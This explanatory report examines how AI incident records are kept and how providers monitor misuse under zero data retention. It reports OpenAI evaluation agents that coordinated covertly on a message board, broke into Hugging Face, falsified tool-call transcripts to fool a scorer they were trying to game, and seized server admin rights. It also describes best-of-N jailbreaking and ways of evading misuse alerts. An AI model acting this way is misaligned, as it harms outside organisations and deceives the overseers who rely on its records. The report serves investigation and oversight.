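That number is hard to interpret without the reviewing model's error rates. If every exchange were harmless, a false-positive rate of nine in a million would still produce about 1,197 flags. The number also excludes harmful exchanges that the model missed. Anthropic could estimate how many there were from planted examples and a random sample of unflagged exchanges about biology, where misuse is more likely than in the traffic as a whole.

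A search also can't replace the missing classifiers, which would have blocked a dangerous answer before the person received it. The review might find that answer eleven months later. The transcript would show what the person asked and what the model answered, but not what the person did with the answer.

A short retention period would have made even this limited check impossible for most of the traffic. If the exchanges were spread evenly over the eleven months and Anthropic had deleted each one after 30 days, 121 million would have been gone by the end of the gap and about 12 million would have remained. A six-month rule would have left about 73 million. Anthropic would have had no exchanges to search from customers with zero data retention.

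### Records in the Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be solving separate cybersecurity tests. They coordinated through an improvised message board on an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software packages.

There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a note to other agents on 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop it. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the board mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents set up a new board the next day.

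The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and at first did not connect it to the intrusion. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. By comparing their records, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

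If OpenAI had kept records for only 30 days, on 20 July it would still have had everything from 20 June onwards, including the whole attack. It would have lost its records from May, which show how the agents first learned to leave messages for each other. Someone had noticed the board within two weeks of the first note, but that would have helped only if they had also arranged to save the records.

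OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records it had. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. The table lists the main records they used and the problems with each.

| Record | What the investigators had | What was missing or doubtful | How they dealt with it |
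|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 other messages | No messages from before 6 July, and possible tampering before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July | Searched the transcripts for successful edits or deletions and found none |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' full reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, often because containers had reset | Took 100 random messages and looked for the step that wrote each one |
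| Times | The approximate start and end of each transcript | The time of each action | Estimated the times and checked the method against 20 exact ones |
| Tool calls | The commands and results in the transcripts | False entries in at least 96 transcripts | Searched all the transcripts for signs of falsification |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | The internal research model behind about 95% of them | Relied on its transcripts |

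METR saw no board activity from the ten days before OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July, and it received only one transcript from that period. The missing messages may still exist. OpenAI wiped the board by switching to a new copy of the service, and it says it preserved the old storage.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as the gaps in them. For the first two visits, OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts. These could show how agents attacked, but not how many used the board without attacking. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any transcript that mentioned the board and supplied 1,196. From those, the investigators could estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

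The fuller records also helped the investigators correct mistakes. They had thought that a word appearing throughout the messages was the name of a phase in a large project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

The false entries undermine the usual assumption that a transcript shows which commands an agent ran. Some of these agents had tampered with the system that carried out their tool calls, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the preparations, but METR can't rule out subtler cases. To check for this tampering, an investigator has to compare the transcript with an environment log that the agent could not access.

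Agents could also have altered the environment log in this case, because they had gained administrative rights over the message board's servers by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages, partly because they had little reason to.

The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of what they wrote was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that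 it had deliberately misled the investigators, though they noticed no instance of this.

Even so, the transcripts changed the account of why the attack happened. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to their tests in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". After reading the agents' reasoning and messages, METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. A server log records which files an agent took, but an agent could take the same files with either motive.

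METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also could not run the kind of experiment that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. A company that preserves evidence should therefore keep the exact model and a copy of the environment along with the transcripts. It can still keep a dangerous model locked away, as long as investigators can use it under supervision.

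### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for some logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider of such a system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

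These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices.

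Whether these rules cover an agent depends mainly on what it does. They would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that repairs software, however long it works and whatever systems it can reach. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. The evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore probably fall outside these retention duties, even though they led to break-ins at real organisations.

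The required content is also limited. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it does not mention prompts, reasoning or tool results. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

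In a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most types of system log for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. Agencies had to keep recordings of full network traffic for only 72 hours. The budget office can replace or withdraw the memorandum without new legislation, so an agency needs to check which version is in force.

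The memorandum covers federal information systems, including those that contractors host for an agency. If an agency's AI agent queried one of the agency's databases, the agency could have to keep the log of that query for these periods. The memorandum was written before such agents were in use and has no category for their transcripts. It does not apply to a private company's own systems, so it would not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to keep any of the records described here.

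The next table applies three retention periods to the cases in this section, whether or not the law covers those cases. The thirty-month period is the total under the memorandum.

| Event | Time until discovery | After 30 days | After six months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 7 to 9 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| First note between OpenAI's agents, May 2026 | At least 69 days until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
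| Earliest incidents in Anthropic's July review, April 2026 | 85 to 114 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Incident with an early version of Opus 4.6, January 2026 | 182 to 242 days | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |
| First unfiltered contractor exchanges, May 2025 | About 11 months | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |

A six-month retention period would have been too short for two of the five cases. Actual delays may be longer than the table suggests, because it can include only events that someone has discovered, and in all five the records still existed when the search began.

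## Detecting misuse when customers do not want their data kept

Anthropic and OpenAI could search those old records because they had made and kept them. A provider's record of a customer's agent session contains the customer's data, and many businesses want the provider to delete that data as soon as the model has answered.

### Why customers ask for zero data retention

Some customers owe other people confidentiality. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples of material that only certain people may see. It also explains that when a company lets another supplier store its data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Storing the data creates this work even if the provider promises that nobody there will look at the data.

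Stored transcripts are an attractive target for thieves, since a single session can contain source code, customer records and working passwords.

If a company keeps customers' data, a court can also order it to hand that data over. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the New York Times's copyright lawsuit compelled OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats.

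By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can have their content left out of these logs under "zero data retention", but there are exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. Its dedicated interface for agents and its file storage aren't eligible for zero data retention. If an agent sends data to an outside tool, the company that runs the tool applies its own retention policy. A customer with zero data retention may therefore have parts of an agent's session stored in several places it doesn't control.

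### Why providers want to read requests together

Under zero data retention, automated checks examine each request as it arrives, and the provider then discards the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success.

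Attackers can also split a large operation into smaller parts that look harmless. In an example reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, each request looks like ordinary research, but together the requests may reveal an attempted cyberattack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation that Anthropic documented in September. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, and in it an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

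A short calculation shows how much a monitor can gain by combining requests. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is twice as common from attackers as from other users. After *n* such requests from one account,

odds that the account belongs to an attacker = 2ⁿ / 9,999

One request raises the probability only to about one in 5,000. Ten raise it to 9%, and 20 raise it to 99%. If the attacker spreads the 20 requests over 20 accounts, the probability for each account stays at one in 5,000 unless the provider can link the accounts. These figures treat the requests as independent evidence, but a security researcher may also send 20 of them, so in practice the probability should rise more slowly.

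The provider could run this calculation without keeping any text by storing a suspicion score for each request and adding up the scores. But a score, like any label, records only what its designers thought to measure. If a request looks innocent until a later one reveals its purpose, its score will be low and the provider will have no text to reread. This is a better reason to keep text than the number of requests alone.

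The argument is weaker within a single agent session. The request that follows the database query at step 124 still contains the user's instruction and the credentials opened at step 120, so a check on that request could connect all three. It could not do so if the harness had compacted the conversation, a subagent had started with a fresh context, or an attacker had split the work across sessions.

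### Anthropic's 30-day requirement

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and is more widely available. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, including those covering access through other companies' cloud platforms. Customers could still use older models without retention.

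Under the June policy:

1. Anthropic stores the prompts and outputs. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud company.
2. Automated systems search the stored text for signs of harm.
3. No Anthropic employee can read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag.
4. A log that reviewers can't suppress or change records every time one of them opens the data.
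5. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Eligible customers could also add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data. Anthropic said it would not train models on this data.

In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also said the policy could harm its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

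Customers objected to retention, and those in regulated industries had particular trouble using the new models. Anthropic says they generally understood the reasons for retention, but many could not accept another company storing their data or having its employees review it. The customers' own staff already had the training and clearance to review it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI offered a different answer on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was already testing with some customers. It works as follows:

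1. The existing automated checks examine each request as before.
2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
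5. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI.

OpenAI listed agents among its reasons for the system. For example, an agent might continue after someone has told it to stop, and a monitor can detect this only if it has both the instruction to stop and the agent's later actions.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had said little in the preview about how the system would work, including how it would deal with false positives. OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September.

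### Anthropic's change of course

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored text to the customer's own cloud account. The company had designed it with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat after pressure from businesses. Anthropic retreated on who keeps the data, but The Stack noted that customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor.

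The temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with the June policy. Anthropic had argued that detecting the most serious misuse required keeping text, then allowed some customers to use the same class of model without having their text kept. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement mainly to customers' own internal business applications. Real-time classifiers continue to run, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. The company may have judged that known businesses using the model internally were a small risk. It may also have worried about losing them to OpenAI. The announcement came 13 days after OpenAI's preview, but work with 100 customers had probably begun earlier, so the timing alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

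### What has happened since

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. In late November it was still available to only a small group of companies, and OpenAI had not announced a date for a wider release. Its developer documentation refers customers to Appendix A of the white paper, so the paper apparently exists, but a brief search found no public copy. It's therefore unclear how many of the August questions it answers.

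The documentation adds two arrangements to the version with customer storage. OpenAI can notify a particular customer that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

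Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. It works in these steps:

1. The prompts and responses move to the customer's storage, and the temporary copies are promptly deleted.
2. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the audit log. The text has to stay there for 30 days.
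3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the text. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen credentials, among other things.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case* with the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text.
5. The customer's security team opens those transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert and some data about the monitoring, but can't read the transcripts.

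Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described the scans and alerts to Metz and expects the storage fees to be "immaterial". With the earlier illustrative figures, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would pay about $48 a month to hold 30 days of new text. Storing every request whole, with one compaction halfway through each session, would cost it about $4,800 a month. Fees for reading and moving the data would be extra.

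The table compares the arrangements. Its last column describes OpenAI's Private Retention, using the August post where the documentation is silent.

| | Anthropic's June policy | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
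| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer | Customer, according to the August post; the documentation says only that the logs are encrypted |
| How long it stays | 30 days, with exceptions | 30 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who or what reads it | Software, then approved staff if needed | Software, then the customer's staff | Software, then the customer's staff | Software; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires |
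| What the provider's staff receive | The text, after a flag | An alert and monitoring data | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who can investigate | Anthropic's reviewers | Customer | Customer | Customer, from its own records |

In their announcements, neither company gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, or explains whether the software can connect the parts of an attack spread across two customers with separate storage and keys. This matters because Anthropic's original argument depended partly on comparing accounts. The software might be able to compare a few technical details, such as network addresses, without combining the customers' text, but neither company describes such a method.

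It is also unclear what happens if a customer deletes the text early, withdraws the key or ignores an alert. Any of these could stop the monitoring or make an alert useless. A provider could then suspend access to the model, but a customer would need to know in advance how quickly an innocent storage fault could lead to suspension.

Encryption also protects the text only while nobody is using it. The monitor has to decrypt the text to read it, and the model needs readable text to answer. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses *confidential computing*, in which special hardware isolates data while a program processes it. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider check which program the hardware is running. OpenAI has begun a closed test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to protect prompts and answers during processing. *Private AI clouds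 are the future of inference* warns that customers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse-monitoring system, among others.

### The case for each approach

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, on the original dispute. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. Gogia adds that both approaches have to retain some information, because no system can detect behaviour over time otherwise.

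The best argument for letting the provider keep the text is that its investigation then doesn't depend on the customer's honesty or competence. The provider can compare accounts at different companies, check whether a flag is correct and search again when it learns of a new kind of attack. It may also be the only party able to recognise that attack. A small company with no security team might not know what to do with an accurate Safety Case.

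Thirty days is still a short time to keep data for later searches, so the June policy is better suited to continuous automated monitoring than to investigating incidents that someone discovers months later.

However, a customer may have no right to give the provider this access. If a bank's contract forbids it to place client data with another company, a careful review procedure at that company doesn't lift that restriction. The provider may also change its terms, as Anthropic did in June. A customer that can't accept the terms may switch to a model with no cross-session monitoring, in which case a strict retention rule would reduce how much activity anyone monitors.

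The customer is also often better able to judge whether flagged activity is misuse. It may be the only one who knows that an apparent break-in was a penetration test it had ordered. It can also keep the transcripts for a year and search them later, whereas the provider would delete its copy after 30 days.

Customer storage does not fully satisfy critics of retention, because "zero data retention" here means only that the provider keeps nothing. A company that previously had no stored prompts now has at least 30 days of them in its own cloud account. An attacker could steal them, and someone suing the company could ask a court for them.

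### What a provider can learn from a label

Suppose the developer in the 400-step session works for a customer of OpenAI, and the monitor sends OpenAI the label "unauthorised access, medium severity".

The label suggests that something improper happened but doesn't prove it. With the error rates in the earlier example, fewer than one flag in thirteen would be correct, and OpenAI couldn't tell which. Several labels from one customer would be stronger evidence, unless they all came from the same harmless activity, such as a security test.

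OpenAI could not tell from the label exactly what the agent did, such as which database it queried or whose credentials it used. It also could not judge whether this was deliberate. If no label arrived, OpenAI could not conclude that the session was free of misuse.

The customer can answer far more, but perhaps not everything. The stored prompts and responses resemble the provider's record described earlier, so they may lack the full result of the database query and any record of who approved it. Gogia similarly describes Private Safety Processing as a way to detect misuse, not as a company's forensic record, and adds that OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. A customer that wants to reconstruct its agents' conduct should therefore keep its own full log as well.

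OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings. For customers who keep their own data, a high coverage figure would mean only that software had scanned the activity. Outsiders would also need to know how often customers investigated the alerts and what they found.

### Contesting a false alarm

False alarms will take up a good deal of customers' time. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, its security team receives ten false cases a day, which take five hours to investigate at half an hour each. Gogia thinks zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without removing it.

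The larger difficulty is appealing an account restriction caused by a false alarm. OpenAI lets the customer appeal by sharing relevant content, but that may be the content the customer asked OpenAI not to keep. A law firm might be unable to share a privileged document even to regain access. The firm could remove the names and share the rest, or ask an independent reviewer with the right clearance to report only a conclusion. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such systems.

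If the customer does share a transcript, the provider also needs to know that nobody has edited it. A hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, could help. When the model answers, the provider would hash the text together with a long random number. It would keep the hash, and the customer would store the random number with the text. The provider could later confirm that a shared transcript was unchanged, but it could not use the hash to learn anything about transcripts the customer did not share. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

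### When the customer is the attacker

An alert sent to a dishonest customer warns them that they are under suspicion. Anthropic's Safety Cases include the identifiers of flagged transcripts, so an attacker could see which sessions triggered alerts and change tactics until the alerts stopped. The attacker could also delete the transcripts and report a false alarm.

The provider would find it hard to detect dishonest dismissals from customers' replies. If one flag in thirteen is correct for honest customers, more than a third of them would find nothing wrong in any of their first thirteen flags, so a dishonest customer who dismissed thirteen in a row would not stand out.

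Providers have some protection because they approve customers for zero data retention individually, which makes it harder for an anonymous attacker to get, and they can suspend an account based on a severe or repeated label. OpenAI's Safety Retention goes further by letting people read flagged content. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would give a dishonest customer time to stop. Safety Retention also appears to apply only to later requests, so the evidence of earlier misconduct would remain with the customer.

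The new systems are much better suited to catching a dishonest employee. The employer's security team receives the alert, has the authority to investigate and usually wants to know the truth. The team should make sure the employee can't read the alerts or delete the transcripts.

### When someone has stolen the account

A customer whose account has been stolen has a strong reason to investigate, and an alert may be its first sign of the theft. Anthropic named stolen credentials as one of its main reasons for monitoring traffic over time. A thief may use the model at unusual hours or for work the customer never does, and each request can look normal to someone who doesn't know the customer's habits.

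The outcome depends on what the thief has stolen. A key that only allows requests to the model gives no access to the storage, so the transcripts and alerts remain safe. A thief with administrative control of the company's cloud account might be able to read the alerts, delete the transcripts and withdraw the encryption key, which would leave the provider with only a label and no response from the customer.

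A company can reduce this risk by keeping the transcripts and Safety Cases in a separate cloud account, with different administrators and a setting that prevents early deletion. It should also give the provider a way to reach its security team without relying on the main account.

The same separation protects the record from the customer's own agents. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's monitoring can also identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database. An agent with such access might be able to reach the storage that holds its transcript. Under the June policy, an agent confined to the customer's systems could not have reached the provider's copy. When the customer stores the transcript, the customer has to provide that protection itself.
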